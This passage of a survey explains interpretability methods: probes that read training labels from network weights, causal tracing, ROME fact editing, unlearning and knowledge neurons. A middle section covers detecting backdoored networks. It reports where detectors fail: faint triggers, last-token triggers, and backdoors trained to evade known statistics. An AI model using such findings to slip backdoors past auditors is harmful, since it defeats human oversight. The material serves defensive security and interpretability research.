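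ProbeX can also name categories that were absent from its training. The researchers fine-tuned thousands of copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on five to ten pictures of one category, mostly animal breeds. They trained a probe to turn a copy's weights into a vector close to the one that CLIP, a model linking images and text, assigns to the category's name. For copies fine-tuned on one of 30 new categories, the closest name was correct 89.8% of the time. Accuracy was 50.5% in a test with 150 new categories and fewer networks per category in training.

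### The blind spot

A set of 128 probe vectors cannot cover all 768 input directions of a matrix. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, spell out the consequence. Suppose Z is a matrix for which ZU = 0. Then

```
(X + Z) U = X U + Z U = X U
```

so X and X + Z give the encoder identical responses, and no encoder can tell them apart. Storing Lyon → France in the toy matrix, with key (0, 0, 1), is an example:

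```
X = [ 1  0  0 ]     Z = [ 0  0  1 ]     X + Z = [ 1  0  1 ]
    [ 0  1  0 ]         [ 0  0  0 ]             [ 0  1  0 ]
```

The probe (1, 0, 0) returns the first column of any matrix it is applied to. That column is (1, 0) in both cases, so the probe does not detect the new fact, which is stored entirely in the third column.

Heo and colleagues' method, MVProbe, looks at the matrix in four ways. It multiplies X by one set of probes and the transposed matrix Xᵀ by another. It also probes two Gram matrices, which are tables of dot products. XXᵀ records how similar each pair of rows is, and XᵀX does the same for columns. In the toy example, each view has a single probe:

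| View | Response | Probe | Without Lyon | With Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | X u | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Column | Xᵀ v | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Row Gram | X Xᵀ w | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Column Gram | XᵀX z | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

The bottom row uses the same probe as the top row. It detects Lyon because the column Gram matrix compares every column with the first one, and Lyon's column is identical to Paris's. The extra views let the probes detect more cases, but if Lyon had mapped to Japan instead, its column would be at right angles to Paris's, and all four of these probes would miss it.

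Responses from the Gram matrices can be much larger than the others and dominate the combined result, so MVProbe rescales the responses from each view before combining them. Rescaling raised accuracy for 89% of the matrices tested, and the average gain across all of them was 2.8 points. The next table compares MVProbe with ProbeX on the CIFAR-100 task, using Heo and colleagues' own runs of both.

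| Method | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX, 128 probes | 81.6 | 88.1 | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| ProbeX, 512 probes | 87.2 | 90.3 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| MVProbe, row view only | 90.4 | 89.1 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| MVProbe, all four views | 92.2 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |

The blind spot explains only part of the improvement. For the ResNets, MVProbe with the row view alone scored almost nine points above ProbeX, even though it has the same kind of blind spot, so most of the gain must come from the rescaling or the different encoder. The ResNet matrix also has only 256 columns, so ProbeX with 512 probes could cover every input direction and have no blind spot, yet it still scored five points below MVProbe. The blind spot better explains the results for the three vision transformers, where the extra views added three to four points.

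*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows how many probes, or inputs passed through a whole network, are enough to determine the function it computes. If the network has q parameters and its activation functions are smooth in a strict mathematical sense, 2q + 1 randomly chosen probes are almost always enough, which is 4,001 for a network with 2,000 parameters. If researchers also record the activations after every layer, they generally need only one more probe than the widest layer has neurons, provided the activation functions never give the same output for two different inputs. No finite number of probes is enough for ReLU networks, because a network can always contain a small bump that falls between the probes. MVProbe and ProbeX use far fewer probes than these guarantees require, but they can still work because a label such as "trained on photographs of bears"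 depends on much less than the complete function.

Adding still more views doesn't help much, according to Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*. They extended MVProbe to products of three and four copies of the matrix and compared the results with equally large probes that lacked the new views. The extended version did better for the ResNets and worse for DINO. What did help was subtraction, as in the previous section. They probed the difference between each network and its ancestor, X − B, instead of X itself:

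| What the probes multiply | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights (MVProbe) | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Difference from the ancestor | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Difference from a learned reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

This gain cannot come from extra information. The response (X − B)U equals XU − BU, and BU is the same for every network in the family, so the subtraction only removes a constant. The same goes for the Gram views. But the constant is large compared with the differences between these networks, and removing it makes learning easier for an encoder trained on a few hundred of them.

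The learned reference in the bottom row starts as the average of the fine-tuned networks and then changes during training. It works even if the base model's weights are unreleased, as long as enough networks fine-tuned from that model are public.

### Detecting backdoors across many networks

TrojAI also treated each network as a single training example, but for security. Its organisers gave competing teams labelled sets of clean and backdoored networks, then tested the teams' detectors on networks the teams had never seen. One common approach was to summarise each weight matrix with statistics such as its mean, largest entry and singular values, and train a standard classifier on them. Reese and colleagues report that one such system had an AUROC of 0.99 on two rounds of malware-detecting networks and one round of game-playing agents. Its AUROC was 0.95 on language models, 0.75 on networks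 that locate objects in images, and 0.72 on a third round of malware-detecting networks.

Linear classifiers on the raw weights also performed unevenly. One scored 0.99 on image classifiers but 0.52 on object locators, where the best competing method scored 0.93.

The report concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when labelled reference networks are available. In one comparison using the same dataset and type of trigger, the method's accuracy fell as the networks grew. A large network has spare capacity, particularly if its task is easy, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Reese and colleagues caution that other factors varied along with size. Larger networks produce more statistics, which require more training examples, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

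In their view, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. It searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. This takes much more computation than weight analysis, but it produces a candidate trigger that an auditor can test, while weight analysis yields only a probability. Detectors of both kinds also tended to overfit to the particular networks in each round.

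A detector trained on backdoored examples may also recognise only the kinds of backdoor in its training data. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to do without such examples. They also replaced the small encoder with Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model of about 3 billion parameters, which takes weights as input much as Activation Oracles take activations. The networks they studied were tiny transformers with one layer, eight numbers per token and about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. Each row of a weight matrix became one input token for the language model, tagged with the matrix it came from.

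They first checked that the language model could use the weights at all, by training it to predict what a tiny transformer would compute. Its accuracy at multiplying a matrix by a vector stayed at chance for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. When it had to predict the result of a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%. The block computes h + MLP(h), and a classifier that used only h and ignored the MLP's weights scored 45.1%. The language model had learned the same shortcut, predicting from h without using the matrices.

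To solve this, the language model now makes five passes, one per matrix multiplication, and ordinary code does everything in between, including the activation function and the additions. This reached 99.0% accuracy on new networks. Ordinary code could do the multiplications too, and here it already supplies the network's structure. The result therefore shows that a language model can take in weights accurately, but not that it can work out what a network does.

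For the security test, Kabra and colleagues trained a version of the language model to answer 17 kinds of question about the weights, such as whether the attention value matrix was unusually large. The training set of about 4,400 networks included many with deliberate but harmless defects and none with a backdoor. One defect resembled a backdoor because it made a network associate one token with one class wherever the token appeared. They scored each test network using the model's answers to 13 of the questions.

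When the trigger was always the first token, the AUROC was 0.93. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, the oracle also flagged 20% of the clean ones. That error rate would be a serious problem in practice. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty of the flagged networks would be genuine cases. On a mixture of four types of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.81. The breakdown includes the best hand-made statistic, which measures the strength of the attention value and output matrices:

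| Backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger is the first token | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, with training to evade known statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Same, but much fainter | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trigger is the last token | 0.516 | 0.744 |

The hand-made statistic performed best on the type of attack it was designed for and no better than chance on two others. The oracle performed more consistently, which helps a defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a small detector trained on the same harmless defects would do as well. Starting from the simulation model's weights also lowered the oracle's overall score to 0.73, although its score rose to 0.974 for triggers at the first token and fell to chance for the faint ones.

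The oracle's weaker score on last-token triggers suggests that it relies on one particular effect that backdoors have on the weights. Information about a trigger at the first position has to pass through the attention value and output matrices to reach the position where the network makes its prediction, which leaves those matrices unusually strong. A trigger at the last position is already where the prediction is made, so the network can process it in the MLP layer instead. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism. The approach is also hard to scale because the number of input tokens grows with the size of the network. The researchers expect it to become impractical beyond a few million weights unless the input can be compressed.

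### What the best-scoring layer means

Researchers usually train a weight probe on each layer in turn and keep the one that scores highest on validation data. It is tempting to conclude that this layer is where the networks keep what they learned. (A layer here is a single weight matrix, and each of the vision transformers has 74.) MVProbe beat ProbeX on 311 of 327 layers, and the individual scores show how much the answer depends on the probe:

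| Networks and layer | ProbeX | MVProbe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 59 | 83.2 | 88.4 |
| ResNet, 67 | 81.6 | 92.2 |
| Supervised ViT, 59 | 89.4 | 92.1 |
| MAE, 64 | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| DINO, 47 | 72.5 | 78.3 |
| DINO, 59 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, 200 categories, 110 | 16.0 | 88.8 |
| Stable Diffusion, 1,000 categories, 94 | 9.4 | 89.4 |

MVProbe can identify the training category from layer 110 of Stable Diffusion almost nine times out of ten, although ProbeX's score suggests that the layer is nearly uninformative. Among the ResNets, ProbeX scored highest on layer 59 by a small margin, while MVProbe scored highest on layer 67 by a clear margin. ProbeX's small margin may be noise, since its scores for the same layer of supervised ViT differed by more than a point between two of Heo and colleagues' tables. But a low score is poor evidence that a layer lacks the information, as it was for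 activation probes.

The best layer also varies between networks with identical architectures. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* reports different best layers for MAE and supervised ViT, and suggests that the two use their layers for different functions. The difference could equally arise because fine-tuning changed different matrices by different amounts. A weight probe scores well on a matrix when fine-tuning changes it in ways that vary with the label from one network to the next. If fine-tuning leaves a matrix unchanged, the matrix is the same in every network of the family, so a probe on it can do no better than guessing, even if the networks cannot recognise anything without it.

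In the vision transformers, scores tended to rise at the attention value matrices, by an average of 6.2 points over the preceding matrix for supervised ViT, 3.8 for MAE and 2.7 for DINO. Heo and colleagues infer that the value matrix is the "primary repository" for features relevant to the task, but they did not test this by removing or swapping the value matrices. For Stable Diffusion, however, the best layer for ProbeX was a query matrix.

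Finding a single fact with this method would be even harder. To look for Rome → Italy, researchers would need hundreds of related networks, some trained on the fact and some not, and the probe might succeed for the wrong reason. In the toy matrix, storing Rome changes the first column from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0), because Rome's key overlaps with Paris's. A weight probe with the single vector (1, 0, 0) could therefore identify without error which matrices contain Rome by detecting the damage to the Paris fact. It would not read the third column, where most of Rome's key lies.

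## Causal tracing and editing as tests of location

A weight probe needs hundreds of related networks, so it is of little use for finding where a single model stores one fact. The best-known method for that is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to pick out a range of layers, then rewrote facts in the weights of those layers. The edits worked, which they took as confirmation that they had found the right place. In later experiments, edits also worked in layers where tracing finds little.

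### Restoring one activation at a time

Causal tracing runs a model on the same prompt in three ways. For example, GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle".

1. On the clean prompt, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers store every activation from this run.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The model has lost most of the information about which landmark the sentence describes, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
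3. They run the noised prompt once more, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the activation with the stored one from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as normal.

```
tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised prompt, one activation restored)
               − p(Seattle | noised prompt)
```

If restoring some activation raised the probability to 0.47, its tracing effect would be 0.469, about half of what the noise removed. Repeating step 3 for every token and layer gives a map of where restoration helps. The probabilities with and without noise come from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which restored several neighbouring layers at once because restoring a single layer often has only a small effect.

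Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoration helped in the final layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. It also helped in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, such as the "le" of "Needle". Restoring the residual stream there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of an MLP layer at that token recovered a peak of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer.

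Restoring an activation can bring back the answer even if the activation doesn't contain it. In the toy matrix, restoring the Tokyo key brings back Japan, but the key contains nothing about Japan and the matrix supplies it. Meng and colleagues tested for this by restoring the clean stream at one layer while holding all the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those activations had carried the identity of the subject and still needed the MLP layers to look up the fact. Restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before, so the lookup had already happened by then. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such change.

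From this they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact.

### Writing a fact into a matrix

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats W2, the output matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory of key-value pairs and overwrites one of them.

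The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. The value v comes from a search for a vector that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark stays a landmark. The edit is then

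```
W_new = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)      where r = v − Wk
```

The vector r is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The researchers use Wikipedia text to estimate C, a table of how activations vary together. The added term has the same form as a single stored pair.

Suppose somebody wants the toy matrix that holds only Paris and Tokyo to place Tokyo in France. The current output for Tokyo is (0, 1) and the new one should be (1, 0), so r is (1, −1). The two keys are at right angles, so C makes no difference here, and the edit adds (1, −1) times the Tokyo key:

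```
[ 1  0  0 ]   [ 0   1  0 ]   [ 1  1  0 ]
[ 0  1  0 ] + [ 0  -1  0 ] = [ 0  0  0 ]
```

Tokyo now gives (1, 0), which represents France. Paris still gives (1, 0), because its key has a 0 where the Tokyo key has a 1.

C matters when keys overlap. Adding Rome → Italy as a plain pair cut the output for Paris to 0.4. If C is computed from the keys of all three cities, then C⁻¹k for Rome is (0, 0, 1.25), which is at right angles to the Paris key. ROME would then change the top row to (1, 0, −2), and the outputs for all three cities would keep their full strength. In a real model, C reflects which directions are common in text, so it limits the average damage without protecting any particular fact. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving the other facts in the matrix. ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers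 and can insert thousands of facts in one pass, but unrelated behaviour drifts as the edits accumulate.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives three scores for GPT-2 XL as percentages.

| | New answer beats the old one | Same, for reworded prompts | Similar subjects keep their answers |
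|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After the edit, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer.

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects had peaked. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

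### Does tracing tell an editor where to edit?

That comparison used average tracing effects and average editing scores. Hase and colleagues compared the two for each fact. They had noticed that tracing placed many facts in GPT-J outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Peter Hase told AXRP that about a fifth of facts seemed to be in later layers, so editing those facts there looked like an easy way to improve editing.

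They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one layer per attempt, and measured

```
rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)
```

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

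At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts that tracing placed at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score and compared their R², the share of the variation that a regression explains:

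| Predictor of the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Most of the 0.947 presumably reflects failures at the last layer, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain among the other layers. Scores on reworded prompts varied more for reasons other than the layer, but tracing hardly helped there either. The choice of layer had an R² of 0.279 on those prompts, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.303. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where an editor would have most reason to trust the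 location.

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task for the comparison, because tracing measures what restores a true answer, which has no obvious bearing on where to write a different one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning that limits how far any single weight can move. They fine-tuned either one layer or five. The examples in the table use the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

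| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in R² from adding tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | give the answer the model gave when the name was noised | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | make "Spain" unlikely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | answer "Spain" even when the name is noised | 0.032 |

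Tracing results were meaningfully related to editing success only in Fact Forcing, and only with fine-tuning. Fact Forcing is the editing task most similar to tracing, because it uses the same noised input and aims for the same right answer, though nobody would want such an edit in practice. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

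### The same edit in an empty matrix

According to Hase, an edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an editor can insert a correction before or after the place where the original information enters.

The toy matrix makes this concrete. Let W be the original matrix with Paris and Tokyo, and let V be a second matrix that reads the same keys, adds its output to the same stream, and contains only zeros. Leave W alone and make the Tokyo edit in V:

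```
V = [ 0   1  0 ]
    [ 0  -1  0 ]
```

| City | Output of W (unedited) | Output of V (edited) | Sum in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tokyo | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The sums are the same for every input as when the edit went into W, because adding two matrices before multiplying gives the same result as adding their outputs afterwards. V would get a perfect score on an editing test, although it had never held anything about Tokyo. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited matrix.

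Real layers are less interchangeable than W and V. Layers in between would read the stream while it still pointed to Japan, and each layer receives a different version of the key. On AXRP, Hase called the explanation speculative and cited an experiment that swapped whole layers in BERT. Swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, but swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30. Yet he found that when tracing identified layer 10, an edit at layer 5 or 15 often worked well too, which is puzzling if later layers depend heavily on what earlier ones wrote.

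Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more detailed mechanism. An MLP layer has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on W2's output. Consider a layer with two neurons, where only the second affects W2's output. If the activation is (1, 0) for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for one about the Colosseum, the layer's output is the same for both, so the layer doesn't help distinguish them.

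Now a researcher picks the diagonal direction (1, 1) and copies the Eiffel Tower's reading along it into the Colosseum run. The readings are 1 and −1, so the copy adds (1, 1) to the activation:

```
(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)
```

The second neuron is now on, and W2 passes its activation forward, so the model's answer can change to Paris. Neither prompt switches that neuron on by itself. The intervention turned it on using the difference in a neuron that doesn't affect the output. Copying the whole activation would have produced (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

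Makelov and colleagues found this pattern with real facts in GPT-2 XL. Copying along a single trained direction often made the model give a different landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that W2 ignores, and replacing the layer's entire activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is approximately equivalent to this kind of intervention. Removing the ignored part reduced every rewrite score to less than 0.001. This dependence on the ignored part explains why ROME can succeed almost regardless of what a layer was doing before, though it isn't a flaw in a method meant to change the model.

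An edited fact may also look different inside the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a model that completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". Projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer showed the first hint of the answer at layer 39. After an edit to change the answer to "Germany", that word was already the top token at layer 24. This single example fits the idea that the edit overrides the original recall instead of updating it. The edited layer may also be easier to find than the original fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify edited layers.

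### Editing random attention heads

The problem extends beyond facts and MLP layers. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a claim that a small set of attention heads encodes truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

Following the original method, they trained a probe on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then added a fixed vector, pointing from false answers towards true ones, to the output of those heads as the model wrote its answers. The answers became more truthful while staying informative. The same edit to 16 randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect, and the difference between the chosen heads and 16 random draws was very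 unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By ordinary standards, this is good evidence that the chosen heads play a special role in truthfulness.

But the probes and the added vectors came from the same activations. A head where the probe does badly also gets a poor vector, so the test may have compared the quality of the vectors rather than the importance of the heads. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained a rank-one LoRA on the attention output matrices to make the model favor the true answer over the false one, and restricted it to the chosen heads. For comparison, they trained another that could use every head.

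The trained edit did about as well with the 16 probed heads as with access to all 1,024. So did trained edits on many of the random sets that had failed earlier. Wang and Veitch then tried single heads. Of 24 picked at random, 5 were as effective as training every head, and none of those 5 had a high probe accuracy. If the same proportion held across the model, around 200 heads would each pass the test alone.

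The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to score fixed answers. The heads may be special in that narrower sense, though Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence. Their study tested one model and one behaviour, and there may be many ways to change a model's truthfulness. A trained edit also brings in information from its training examples, so it tests how well a head can steer the model, regardless of what the head did before. But a successful edit at the predicted place is weak evidence of location until someone has tried equally good edits at random places.

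### What tracing can still do

Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where changing the weights will alter the model's output. They credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They also warn that if the two questions differ, a successful edit is no further evidence for a location.

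Some newer studies find better agreement, but they compare averages, as Meng and colleagues did:

- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with higher average tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in blanks. Across layers, tracing and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. Three different localisation methods agreed with one another on both models, so faulty tracing doesn't explain the gap.

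Averaging causal tracing results over many facts can identify a generally good layer to edit, even when tracing a single fact doesn't help choose the layer for that fact. Model editors still mostly use tracing this way. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes editing W2 in early MLP layers as the mainstream approach. *Moir* (2026) traced six versions of current models and chose the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect in each. For Llama 3.1 8B, recall peaked at layer 4. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also compared eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. The direct comparison is the safer guide because it measures how well the edits work.

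Hase suggests that "the fact is in layer 6" is too simple a claim. He argued on AXRP that researchers need circuits, meaning accounts of which components supply a piece of information, which move or transform it, and which use it to produce the answer. *SCAN* (2026) applies this idea by using a circuit for each fact to choose what to edit. In Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, the important components were in both shallow and middle-to-deep layers, and about half were at the last token. After 1,000 sequential edits, the method did better than its competitors on almost every measure. It is a promising editor, but by Wang and Veitch's argument, good editing scores don't prove that the circuits are right.

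Editing can be a good test of location in a network designed for it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied models with a separate memory whose slots can be addressed individually. When such a model recalled a fact, one slot carried 0.93 to 0.98 of the weight. Interventions on the wrong slot left recall intact, a check that the experiments on ordinary transformers fail. The paper leaves open whether other parameters hold related information.

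### Facts that survive an edit

Editing would be especially useful for removing personal data or dangerous knowledge, particularly from models with public weights, where an instruction not to answer gives little protection. But *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) found that people could often still recover facts that ROME and similar methods were meant to delete from GPT-J. Traces of the old answer remained in the activations of intermediate layers, and an edit made with one wording of a question did not always work for other wordings.

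The toy example with two matrices shows how this can happen. After the edit in V, the model answers "France" for Tokyo, but W still holds Tokyo → Japan. Anyone who reads the stream between W and V will find (0, 1), and undoing the change to V brings the old answer back. An edit in W produces the same answers but leaves no trace of Japan. Location may therefore matter a great deal for deletion, even though it hardly affected the rewrite scores that Hase and colleagues measured.

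Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this idea on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They distinguished the layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that judge components by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, tend to favour the extracting components. One of their datasets links each of 1,567 athletes to one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe after each layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to give some athletes a different sport, and compared this with fine-tuning the components selected by tracing, random components, or the whole model.

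They agreed with Hase and colleagues that tracing was a poor guide. Edits at traced locations were often no better than edits to the whole model, and sometimes worse. Edits to the lookup layers held up better in three tests:

- When the question became multiple-choice, models with edits in the lookup layers gave the new answer far more often. Their accuracy was more than 40% higher than with any other location.
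- Probes for the original sport remained almost 100% accurate in the early layers of models with traced edits. They found the least trace of it after edits to the lookup layers.
- The researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. With traced edits, up to 63% of the forgotten facts came back. With edits to the lookup layers, about 20% did.

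Guo and colleagues had the kind of control that Wang and Veitch call for, because they included random locations and gave most of the methods the same number of weights to change. The advantage did not appear in every test, though. When they changed the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, the locations performed about equally. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components they had edited, so that test could not distinguish the methods. If the facts are dangerous, the return of a fifth of them is still a serious failure.

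Researchers still dispute whether localisation helps with deletion in general. *LACUNA* (2026) summarises work by Hase and colleagues as showing that success in unlearning does not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. It also points out that many evaluations are circular, because they use one localisation method to decide where a fact is and then score another by how well it matches, which shows only that the two agree. *LACUNA* avoids this by choosing which individual weights will store a set of facts before the model is trained on them, so researchers can check a method's answer against a known location.

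## Ablation studies of how facts are spread across weights

In an ordinary model, unlike those in *LACUNA*, nobody knows whether a fact occupies a handful of weights or thousands. One view is that a fact sits in a small set of neurons or weights that researchers can find, and that removing the set removes the fact. Another is that many components contribute to each fact, and spare copies can make up for components that fail.

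*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts earlier work on neurons and editing as strong evidence that MLP layers are a place where networks store facts, but Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call the idea that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Most of the evidence comes from ablation, which means switching off part of a network and seeing which answers change.

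### Knowledge neurons and the first challenges

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave the concentrated view its best-known form. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, using fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" for 27,738 facts. They scored every neuron on every prompt by

```
score = a × (average slope of p(right answer) as the activation rises from 0 to a)
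```

where a is the neuron's normal activation. An average slope times a distance is a total change, so the score equals the probability that the model would lose if that one neuron were off. If the right answer has a probability of 0.70 with the neuron and 0.55 without it, the score is 0.15.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron for each prompt, then kept only those shared by most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, though the number partly reflects a choice, because the paper adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed it by about 1%.

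These neurons affect the answer, but a 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.70 to about 0.50, which usually leaves the right answer the most likely. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this objection using grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* With the same method, they found one BERT neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Switching these neurons off shifted the probabilities but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. They concluded that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, and that the knowledge neuron thesis is "at best, an oversimplification". This is partly a dispute over the word "knowledge", since a grammatical pattern stored in two neurons is still concentrated in a small part of the network.

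Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the concentrated view more directly in *Knowledge Localization* by checking whether different wordings of one fact lead to the same neurons. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one wording, divided by the number found for any wording. If three wordings give the sets {a, b, c, d}, {a, e, f, g} and {h, i, j, k}, only a appears more than once among the eleven neurons, so the score is 1/11, or about 0.09.

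Researchers tested whether different wordings of the same fact lead to the same neurons in Llama 3 8B. Under all three localisation methods they tried, 77% of facts fell below their consistency threshold, and those facts scored 0.03 on average. Unstable methods could also produce this result, so they erased neurons as a further test. For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had little effect on the others, scoring 0.04 out of 1 for carry-over. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The researchers propose that neurons are tied to queries rather than facts, and that attention selects which neurons are used to answer.

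Another explanation is that the model stores copies of the same fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that store the same fact, at least one of which has to be active. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) also reports subsets that can each express a fact alone. If so, the scoring method of Dai and colleagues can miss neurons that store a fact, because it switches off one neuron at a time and a neuron with a perfect substitute scores zero.

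### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Ablation studies judge a set of components by three standards. The set is necessary for a fact if removing it makes the model lose the fact. It is sufficient if restoring it alone, in a run that otherwise lacks the fact, brings the answer back. It is specific if neither intervention changes the model's other answers.

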